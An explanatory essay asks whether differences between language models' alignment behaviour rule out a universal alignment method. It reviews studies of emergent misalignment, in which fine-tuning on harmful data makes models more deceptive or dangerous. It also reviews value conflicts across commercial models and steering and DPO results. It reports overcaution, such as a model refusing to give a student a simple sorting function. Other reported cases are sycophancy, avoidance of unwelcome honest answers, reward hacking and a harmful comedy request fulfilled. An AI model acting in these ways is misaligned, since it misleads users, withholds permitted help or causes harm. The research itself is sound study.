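# Does model-specific alignment behaviour rule out a universal alignment method?

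## What the question asks, and four things "universal" can mean

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An alignment property is a measurable feature of a model's behaviour that is relevant to whether it acts as intended, such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. An alignment method is a procedure, applied to a model in training or in use, for improving its alignment properties. Researchers have tried the same methods on many models, and the results often differ between models. Whether these differences mean that no single method can align every model depends on what counts as a single method, and judging this takes some knowledge of how developers build and alter models.

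### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer gradually adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) explains that pretraining gives a model fluent language and a large store of knowledge. It does not give the model the manner of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with the right name, then produced unrelated scraps of web text about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

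That further training is fine-tuning: more training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token, much as it did in pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers instead. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model, to give scores that agree with those choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. In symbols, training maximises the average of

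r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the model wrote, and r the reward model's score. The terms π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities of that answer under the model in training and under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with fewer moving parts. It drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the language model to the human comparisons directly. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

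−log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the starting model as the baseline.

Developers usually combine these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining and its related stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 GPUs. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about nine more days, and the team ran each of those stages several times to find good settings. Two models can thus differ in their training text, in whose judgements shaped them and in dozens of settings, and any of these differences may affect how they respond to later treatment.

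Some alignment methods, such as steering, act on a model while it runs and leave its parameters unchanged. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Steering alters these activations to change the model's behaviour. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some trait or behaviour varies. A common way to find a direction, used in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is to take two groups of prompts that differ in the relevant feature and subtract one group's average activation at a given layer from the other's. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) write steering as h ← αh + λv, where h is the activation and v the vector. Setting α = 1 adds the vector to the activation at strength λ,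 while α = 0 replaces the activation with the scaled vector.

A direction is specific to the model it came from. Activations in two models may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the fortieth number need not have the same role in two separately trained models.

### The argument from variation

The argument against a universal method has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Alignment properties vary across models and training regimes.
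2. A method that works on one model fails on another.
3. Therefore no universal alignment method exists.

There is evidence for both premises. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it ran language models through more than 300,000 generated scenarios, and that at least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways in over 220,000 of them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models can also differ after identical training. They studied emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. They put eight models through the same fine-tuning procedure on thirteen datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

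Da Silva and colleagues tested three kinds of steering method on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse. For code generation, *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) reports that Llama models responded better to DPO, while DeepSeek models did better with a rival technique called BoNBoN. This is a milder case, because the models differ in which method works best rather than in whether a method works at all.

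Almost no published work draws the conclusion from these premises alone. Researchers who find variation tend to give practical advice. The code-generation study recommends testing each pairing of model and training objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that one kind of training suppressed some sorts of misbehaviour in test models and amplified others, and it recommends choosing the method to suit the model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) treats the need to align each model separately as a burden and a limit on generalisation, and proposes a method that needs fewer resources.

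The papers that do deny that a general solution exists argue on grounds other than model-specific behaviour. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states a theorem called "No Universal Alignment Technique", but the proof is a formal impossibility proof that rests on a mathematical construction and uses no observed differences between models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues from contested human values and from the limits of verification, monitoring and training, and grants that narrow, well-specified objectives can be met under restricted conditions.

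So the argument from variation is more a natural thought than a published thesis, but it is still worth taking seriously. It fails as a deduction because its premises concern methods people have tried, while its conclusion concerns every possible method. It has some force as an induction, because if every method tried on enough models has failed somewhere, that is a reason to expect the next one to fail somewhere too. That reason is stronger if the failed methods were more varied. Thirty failed versions of steering, for example, are weak evidence about methods that are nothing like steering.

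### Four senses of "universal"

The conclusion also shifts with the meaning of "universal", and the literature uses the word, or the idea, in at least four ways.

The most demanding practical sense of "universal" is *same component*, in which one fixed object, such as a prompt or a vector, works unchanged in every model. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a candidate called URIAL, which consists of one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) and three worked examples. It brought pretrained models to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones. A single failure is enough to refute a claim that a component works in every model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports such a failure for a different prompt, which was meant to make models report a document's claims faithfully and told them to add no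 knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. Before this prompt was used, Google's Gemma-3 12B had been restating sensitive claims and then adding a separate disclaimer, which the scoring counted as faithful. The new prompt banned the disclaimers, and the model's score on one category of content fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

In the weaker *same procedure* sense, a method is universal if one recipe works on every model, even if its settings and output differ from model to model. An example is early stopping, which means saving copies of the model during training and keeping one from before the misbehaviour starts. The right copy differs by model. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), emergent misalignment typically develops late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned at least three-quarters of the task. On two large open models, early stopping removed the misalignment completely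 in five of seven cases, so the same recipe can be used across models but does not work every time.

*Same explanation* means one account of why models are aligned or misaligned that holds for all of them. Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a latent "misaligned persona" that fine-tuning strengthens. Others, as Domingues and colleagues set out, attribute it to the intent that the training data implies or to features of the training process. Each group has worked with its own models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test the accounts against one another. An explanation could be true of all models without providing a way to fix misalignment, and a method could work on all models before anyone knows why.

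The last sense is a *guarantee for every possible system*, meaning a method proved to align, or to certify, any system that could be built. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives an exact version. It defines an alignment property as a set P of functions that count as safe behaviour, and a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether the function it computes belongs to P. This is a far stronger demand than success on every model in use, because it also covers programs that no developer would ever write.

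*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses "universal" to mean suiting all users. A model offers each user several answers to choose from, and alignment becomes universal as the share of users it suits approaches 100%. This definition leaves open whether one method suits all models.

The Gemma result therefore shows that one prompt is not universal. It is not evidence against a recipe that would write a different prompt for Gemma, and it might even help confirm an explanation that predicted the failure.

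### "For each model" and "for every model"

Much of the argument's pull comes from two sentences that sound alike. Write W(a, m) for "method a works on model m".

- For each model, some method works: ∀m ∃a W(a, m)
- Some method works for every model: ∃a ∀m W(a, m)

The order of the quantifiers matters. If a single method works on every model, then every model has a method that works. The converse can fail, because different models may need different methods. Evidence that each known method fails on some model counts against any known method working on every model, but it is compatible with every model having a method that works.

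Computer scientists know this distinction from algorithm selection, the study of which program to run on which problem. The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) contrasts the "virtual best solver", which uses the best program for each problem, with the "single best solver", the one program that does best overall. In the 2017 contest described in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), the virtual best solver was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best solver on the tasks that measured running time. The field also has an impossibility result, the No Free Lunch theorem, which under its assumptions rules out an algorithm that beats all others on all problems. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to build selectors, which map problems to algorithms.

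Alignment researchers can do the same. In a hypothetical example with three models and two methods, a researcher measures how cleanly each model's activations separate honest from dishonest answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, before applying either method.

| Model | Separation | DPO | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.2 | works | fails |
| Birch | 0.7 | works | works |
| Cedar | 0.9 | fails | works |

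DPO fails on Cedar and steering fails on Ash, so neither is universal. The rule "measure the separation; above 0.5, steer; otherwise, use DPO" assigns DPO to Ash and steering to Birch and Cedar, and succeeds on all three. The rule is a procedure applied to a model to improve its alignment properties, so it is an alignment method by the definition above. On these models, it is also universal in the sense of same procedure. A rule that includes a choice can still count as one method, because ordinary fine-tuning already includes such choices. For example, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at each stage.

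A serious objection is that the rule may be no more than a lookup table. If every model has some method that works on it, then a list pairing each model with a working method is a rule that succeeds on all of them, but it doesn't cover any model that isn't listed. The separation rule does apply to new models, but its cut-off of 0.5 was chosen by looking at the results, and a cut-off of 0.3 fits them equally well. Suppose a fourth model, Elm, has a separation of 0.4. One cut-off would select DPO and the other steering, and the three successes give no reason to prefer either. They are weak evidence anyway. Birch responds to both methods, so choosing a method for each model by coin toss would succeed on all three one time in four. Any rule for choosing between the two methods would also fail on Elm if neither works on it.

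Algorithm selection has already had this problem. Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, showed that under a common way of testing selectors, even uninformative measurements can produce high accuracy. The survey *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) reports that selectors do well when the test problems resemble the training problems and fail on new kinds of problem. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) held out whole types of problem and obtained a median R² of at most −0.16, which is worse than guessing the average every time. These studies concern mathematical optimisation problems, not language models, so the numbers do not carry over, but the same kind of failure easily could.

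A rule of the form "measure the model, then choose the method" therefore counts as a universal procedure only if it works on models that weren't used to develop it. The researcher should fix the measurement and the cut-off in advance and hold out entire model families, because another fine-tuned Llama is a poor test of a rule built on Llamas. The rule should also do better than using the single best method on every model. Such a rule is plausible because some differences between models can be predicted before any method is applied.

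## The case from behaviour: models differ in what they value and how they go wrong

The strongest evidence for the first premise of the argument from variation is an experiment that kept the training the same and changed only the model. Comparisons of commercial models show larger differences in values, but these are harder to interpret because the companies do not all want their models to behave the same way.

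### Eight models, one fine-tuning procedure

That experiment is the study of emergent misalignment by Domingues and colleagues, who built a benchmark called EMERGE for it. Their eight models are open-weight (anyone can download the parameters) and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of the thirteen datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. Most of the datasets contain bad answers on a single subject, such as wrong advice about cars or investments, or computer code with security holes. Every run used one pass through the data, the same learning rate, and the same form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

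The team then tested for eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered 3,202 test items ten times each. Two other language models judged the answers, scoring coherence separately so that gibberish would not count as misbehaviour. To count only emergent misalignment, the team left out test items on the subject of the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code was not asked to write malware.

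Some behaviours are common before any fine-tuning. The original models already gave deceptive answers between 40% and 70% of the time, which leaves less room for a rise than a behaviour that starts near zero. The benchmark therefore divides each rise by the room that was left for it:

Δ_b(D) = [ r_b(M′) − r_b(M) ] / [ 1 − r_b(M) ]

Here M is the original model, M′ is the same model after fine-tuning on dataset D, and r_b is the rate at which its coherent answers show behaviour b. This headroom-normalised shift is 0 if nothing changed, 1 if every coherent answer now shows the bad behaviour, and negative if the model improved. For example, Ministral-3-14B produced dangerous content in 9.7% of its coherent answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised that rate by an average of 58.1 percentage points over the thirteen datasets, so the average shift is 0.581 / (1 − 0.097) = 0.643.

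Averaging the shifts over behaviours and datasets gives each model's overall susceptibility. The table shows it alongside three of the eight behaviours.

| Model | Overall | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
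| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The same procedure thus had a severe effect on one model and almost none on another, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that few models show emergent misalignment. Size does not explain the models' order, and neither does family, since Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B are far apart. The order is also fairly stable across datasets, with the rankings from any two datasets correlating at 0.80 on average. We would expect this if susceptibility is a property of the model rather than a result of chance pairings of model and data.

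The controls show that the bad answers cause the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself. For twelve of the datasets, the team also trained every model on the same prompts with good answers. The overall shift averaged −0.023 across the controls and 0.233 across the harmful versions. The one large exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. Secure code is the only control whose prompts differ from those of its harmful counterpart, so part of Ministral's shift on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

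Deception rose in every model, although the rise in Qwen3.8-27B is too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma-4-31B and Llama had similar normalised shifts (0.425 and 0.446), but their raw rises were 12.3 and 23.7 percentage points, because Gemma-4-31B started with a much higher rate. The models diverge on other behaviours. Gemma-3-12B's shift is close to Ministral's on deception but about an eighth as large on dangerous content.

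A single overall score can hide such differences. Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of misaligned answers to a short list of open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues also asked their fine-tuned models the usual eight questions, and found 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates of misaligned answers. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours measured. The median largest gap within a pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the test items were resampled for a single fine-tuned model.

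The 68% figure is weaker evidence of model-specific misalignment than it appears, because the two members of a pair may differ in their training data as well as in the underlying model. The variation among models trained on the same data, which remains after subtracting each dataset's average profile, is a better guide. One component, which raises all eight behaviours together, accounts for 77.5% of this variation. The next accounts for 9.8% and consists mainly of deception. The eight models therefore differ mostly in how badly they go wrong, and less in the way they go wrong.

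The results at the two ends of the range are also the least secure. Ministral, at one end, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so part of its score may reflect lost ability. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and had only a moderate shift. Qwen3.8-27B, at the other end, has a hybrid architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use attention, the usual way language models combine information from different tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which LoRA did not modify.

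Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning barely affected this model. Two of the datasets directly train hallucination and sycophancy, so the team could check whether each model had learned the behaviour it was trained on. Among the six most susceptible models, the trained behaviour shifted by 0.224 to 0.995. It shifted by about zero in Qwen3.8-27B and by no more than 0.053 in Gemma-4-31B. The checks are rough, with 23 and 71 questions on subjects absent from the training data, but they suggest that the two least susceptible models did not learn the bad behaviour. Without those two and Ministral, susceptibility ranges only from 0.197 to 0.306.

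This explanation still leaves a difference that matters for universal methods, because a training procedure that transforms one model and leaves another almost unchanged has a model-specific effect, even if the cause is how the layers are built. A more serious limitation is that the team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, with one random seed. Their error bars reflect the choice of test items but not random variation in training, so models with similar scores could change order in a second run. Researchers also dispute how far such scores depend on judges and thresholds, though varying the thresholds in this study hardly changed the order.

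### Value conflicts in models from four companies

While EMERGE measures how models change, the 300,000 scenarios mentioned earlier show how models differ as their developers release them. The scenarios come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted to see what models do when principles conflict in their specifications, the written guidelines that developers train them to follow. Such principles may be reasonable separately but conflict in a particular case.

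Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs and used language models to write a user request for each pair that puts the two values in conflict. They also produced versions in which the user strongly prefers one of the values. One scenario concerns whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. They report that Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

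Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible responses for each of the two values, from 0 (extreme opposition to the value) to 6 (extreme support). The researchers then used the scales to score all twelve answers. Disagreement on scenario x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max over the two values of the standard deviation of the models' scores

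A D of 1.5 or more means that at least two models are three or more points apart, the distance from neutral to an extreme. Models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

In the scenarios where models disagreed most, those from the same company tended to resemble each other. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok towards emotional depth. Claude models declined problematic requests up to seven times as often as the others, usually explaining why and offering other help. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without elaborating. For some values, the differences between models did not match these company groupings. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that some models expressed business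 effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

They also counted outliers, answers at least four points away from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 had the most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok wrote a comedy routine about self-harm and suicide for a user who wanted it to be as shocking as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not simply give a short sorting function to a student whose assignment was due the next day.

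The team designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the scoring, which may have affected the results. The models also converged to some extent, with all twelve refusing more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming.

### Self-reports from 22 models

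An easier way to compare models is to ask them about their preferences. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether capable models tend towards alignment regardless of who trains them. If they do, models from different companies should have similar preferences about how they change. The author asked 22 models from five companies how much they would want developers to increase or decrease each of 173 traits in them, such as honesty, deceptiveness or slowness. The models answered each question five times, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). The author also rated each trait from −2 (misaligned) to +2 (aligned) and correlated the models' answers with these ratings.

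The correlation was 0.733 for GPT-5-Mini, 0.723 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.037 for Grok 4.1, which is not significantly different from zero. Models from the same company also differed, with correlations of 0.693 for GPT-5 and 0.579 for its successor, GPT-5.1. However, all 22 models opposed a core of about 25 bad traits, including dishonesty and harmfulness. Part of the pattern reflects a preference for pleasant words. Once the author controlled for how positive each word sounds, GPT-5-Mini's correlation was 0.522, and the correlations for all six Grok models were negative, four of them significantly.

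The ratings rely on a debatable idea of alignment. "Obedient" and "submissive" count as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a model can get a low score by favouring independence. The answers could also be unstable. When asked about becoming "more scheming", Grok 4.1 answered 1 in one run and 5 in another. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, although critics had attacked it for those faults. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* acknowledges that training could have produced both what GPT-4o said and how it behaved.

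Other work suggests that this gap is normal. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user pushed back, and then measured what they did. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04 on average. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seem to draw on general knowledge of AI assistants, with a bias in their own favour. For harmful behaviours, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for a generic agent.

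*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found only a weak relation between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour in test scenarios, and a negative one for some models. Question format also matters. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that their stated preferences matched their forced choices better when they could abstain from stating a preference. When they could also abstain from choosing, the correlation fell to around zero or below. The 22-model study is therefore decent evidence that developers have trained their models to describe themselves differently, but poor evidence that the models would act differently.

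Measurements of behaviour give a more mixed picture. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's pattern of behaviour other models do not share. For each evaluation, they correlated a model's measured rates across situations with the average rates of the other models, and called the result r_pool. Measurement noise limits how high this correlation could be, even for a perfect predictor, and they called that limit c. The model-specific share is then

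1 − (r_pool / c)²

The share was about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It was intermediate for sycophancy and for lying under pressure, and reached about 0.97 in tests of whether models follow policy while acting as agents. These figures are upper bounds and depend on which models are compared. They also leave out differences in level. A model that gave in to pushback exactly twice as often as the others in every situation would have a share of zero, because its rate would rise and fall in exact proportion to theirs.

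Some preferences are very similar across models from different companies. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, so at least one undesirable tendency appears to be common to all of them. Correlations were lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, for occupational tasks that the models had to work on as agents, and a few pairs of models showed almost no agreement on these. Both studies found models less alike in agentic work than in most question answering, though Blandfort and Pawar also found a large model-specific share in a question-answering test of demographic bias.

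### Intended and unintended differences

One objection to using contrasts between companies' models as evidence against a universal method is that developers write different specifications. Suppose one company trains its model to weigh ethical concerns heavily, another trains its model to be efficient, and both use the same method. If the method works perfectly, the models will behave differently because each will follow its own developer's specification.

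A difference between models is intended if their developers aimed for it, and unintended if the developers had the same aim or if the difference departs from what they wanted. Only unintended differences suggest that a method worked better on one model than another.

Much of the contrast between companies may be intended. Anthropic and OpenAI both turn written principles into training signals, but each uses its own principles, which could lead directly to a difference in how readily their models refuse requests. Zhang and colleagues caution that pretraining data and other parts of the training process probably contribute too, so not all of the contrast can be counted as intended. The contrast therefore does not settle whether a universal alignment method is possible.

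The self-reports have the same problem. A reader of *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* objected that xAI seemed to have deliberately trained Grok out of the friendliness it would otherwise have shared with other models. The author replied that if xAI could do this, the pull towards friendliness cannot be very strong. That is a fair answer about attractors, but in giving it the author concedes that the difference may be deliberate. If xAI wanted a less deferential model and got one, its training worked as intended.

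OpenAI's five models are a better test because they share one published specification. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 scenarios in which these models strongly disagreed. The specification may permit several answers, so disagreement alone does not show that a model has departed from it. The team therefore had three language models check the answers against the specification, and counted an answer as failing if a majority judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

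In a sample of 1,000 of the high-disagreement scenarios, all five models passed in 17.9%, where the specification left room for different answers. All five failed in 5.1%, and the researchers trace such cases to contradictions or vague wording in the specification. It requires models to assume that users mean well, for example, and also to avoid risky content. For some requests no answer satisfies both, so no training method could make a model pass. In the remaining 77%, at least one model passed and at least one failed, so a compliant answer was available but models trained towards the same specification did not all give it. Such mixed results made up 22.8% of a random sample of the value conflicts. Both figures are approximate, since any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

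Intended and unintended differences can also occur together. Claude Opus 4 refused many more biology questions than Claude Sonnet 4, mainly because Anthropic had deliberately added a safety filter to Opus. But Anthropic presumably did not intend the filtered model to refuse to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, as it did. Other behaviour is unwanted under almost any specification. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation in a presidential election, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues expect every developer's specification to require political neutrality.

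The OpenAI comparison holds the aim fixed but not the method, because a company may train its models in different ways. The objection has less force against EMERGE, which uses the same training procedure for every model. EMERGE measures each model's shift from its own starting point, so tendencies the developer had already built in do not count. Developers are also unlikely to want a model that becomes deceptive after learning bad advice about cars. Some may have tried harder than others to make their models robust to harmful fine-tuning, but the argument from variation relies on exactly this kind of unequal success at a shared aim. EMERGE cannot establish the second premise, because its fine-tuning was meant to do damage, and methods meant to improve models may not be equally uneven in their effects.

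## The case from methods: what works on one model can fail on another

Researchers have also reported many cases in which a method meant to improve models helps one model and fails on another. The second premise of the argument from variation depends on such cases, but some are much more convincing than others.

### Steering methods that depend on a model's internals

The widest test is the one by Da Silva and colleagues, who took three steering methods that their inventors had tried on only a handful of models. The first is DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), which aims to make answers more factual. It uses a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activation at any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. DoLa picks the earlier layer P whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer L, and scores each plausible token x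 by

log[ q_L(x) / q_P(x) ]

where q_L(x) and q_P(x) are the token's probabilities at the two layers. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The final layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4, while the earlier layer gave them 0.4 and 0.1. Sydney's ratio is 1.25 and Canberra's is 4, so DoLa chooses Canberra. The assumption is that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers, which would make a late rise in probability a sign of truth.

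The original DoLa results covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models from seven families and used the best of several settings for each. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common falsehoods, and FACTOR, which requires choosing the true continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, unsteered | FACTOR, DoLa |
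|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

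Only the original Llama improved clearly on both tests. Pythia gained on one and lost on the other, most models hardly changed, and Qwen 2 72B lost five points on TruthfulQA. Even Llama's gain was smaller than it had seemed, because the inventors had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities, which they are not. This error can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. Correcting it cut Llama's improvement on a second TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

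Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that knowledge builds up gradually across layers. When they traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers, both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one therefore gives little information about which answer is right.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several English words with their antonyms, for example, a language model will usually continue the pattern. A function vector is the combined average output of selected attention heads on such prompts. Researchers add it to the model's activation when they give the model a new word without examples. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer after the model has processed the examples. When the model processes the new word, researchers replace the activation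 at that layer with the task vector.

The team tested these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on eleven tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. Function vectors with roughly their original settings reached 90% of that accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations, and task vectors did so in 35%. Searching over the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised the function vectors' share to 52%, but 24% of combinations still did not reach half of the five-example accuracy.

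Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. This held for some tasks and models, but in Mistral-v0.3 7B the vector for capital cities had little effect until the team included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Both methods assume that at least one layer will respond to the vector, and in some models none did. The team found no pattern in the models' sizes, attention types, vocabularies or other design features that explained which models were hard to steer.

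Producing antonyms is not an alignment property, so these two methods provide only indirect evidence about alignment. Some of the failures also came from the task itself, since translation out of English went badly in many models. The rise from 20% to 52% is more relevant to universality, because it suggests that many failures came from using the same settings on every model. A procedure that searches for settings did much better, though 52% overstates its success because the team counted the best score any setting achieved on the test words.

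### Fine-tuning and guidance from another model

Fine-tuning might work more evenly across models, since it doesn't require finding the right layer or heads. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* tested this on five models, each in a pretrained and a fine-tuned version. Each model generated its own training data, including pairs of good and bad answers to programming tasks. The models then went through SFT on the good answers, followed by either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers and to prefer it to the worst.

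They distinguished functional aims, such as code that runs correctly, from non-functional aims, such as readability and style. For the non-functional aims, another language model rated the answers to 500 problems from 0 to 10. The average ratings for the fine-tuned versions were as follows:

| Model | No further training | SFT | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
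| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 | 6.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that the best choice depends on the model family: DPO for Llama 3, SFT for DeepSeek and no further training for Qwen2.5. Their advice to use BoNBoN on DeepSeek models is based mainly on results from the pretrained versions. The ratings support only the choice of DPO for Llama 3. The larger DeepSeek model's four ratings are within 0.07 of one another and Qwen's are within 0.11, too close to show that any option is better.

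The ratings show that DPO had unequal effects. It raised Llama's rating by 1.11 points, left three models' ratings unchanged and lowered CodeLlama's, although CodeLlama could barely do the task beforehand. Qwen may not have gained because it already had the highest rating and so had little room to improve. That cannot explain why the smaller DeepSeek model, which started two points below Llama, did not gain either.

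A method's effect depends on the model's stage of training as well as its family. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, DPO raised the pretrained Llama-3-8B from 37.2% to 53.0% correct but lowered the fine-tuned version from 61.0% to 56.1%. The drop is only eight problems and may be noise, but the contrast with the 26-problem gain is harder to dismiss. A claim that DPO works on Llama therefore needs to specify the version of the model and the purpose.

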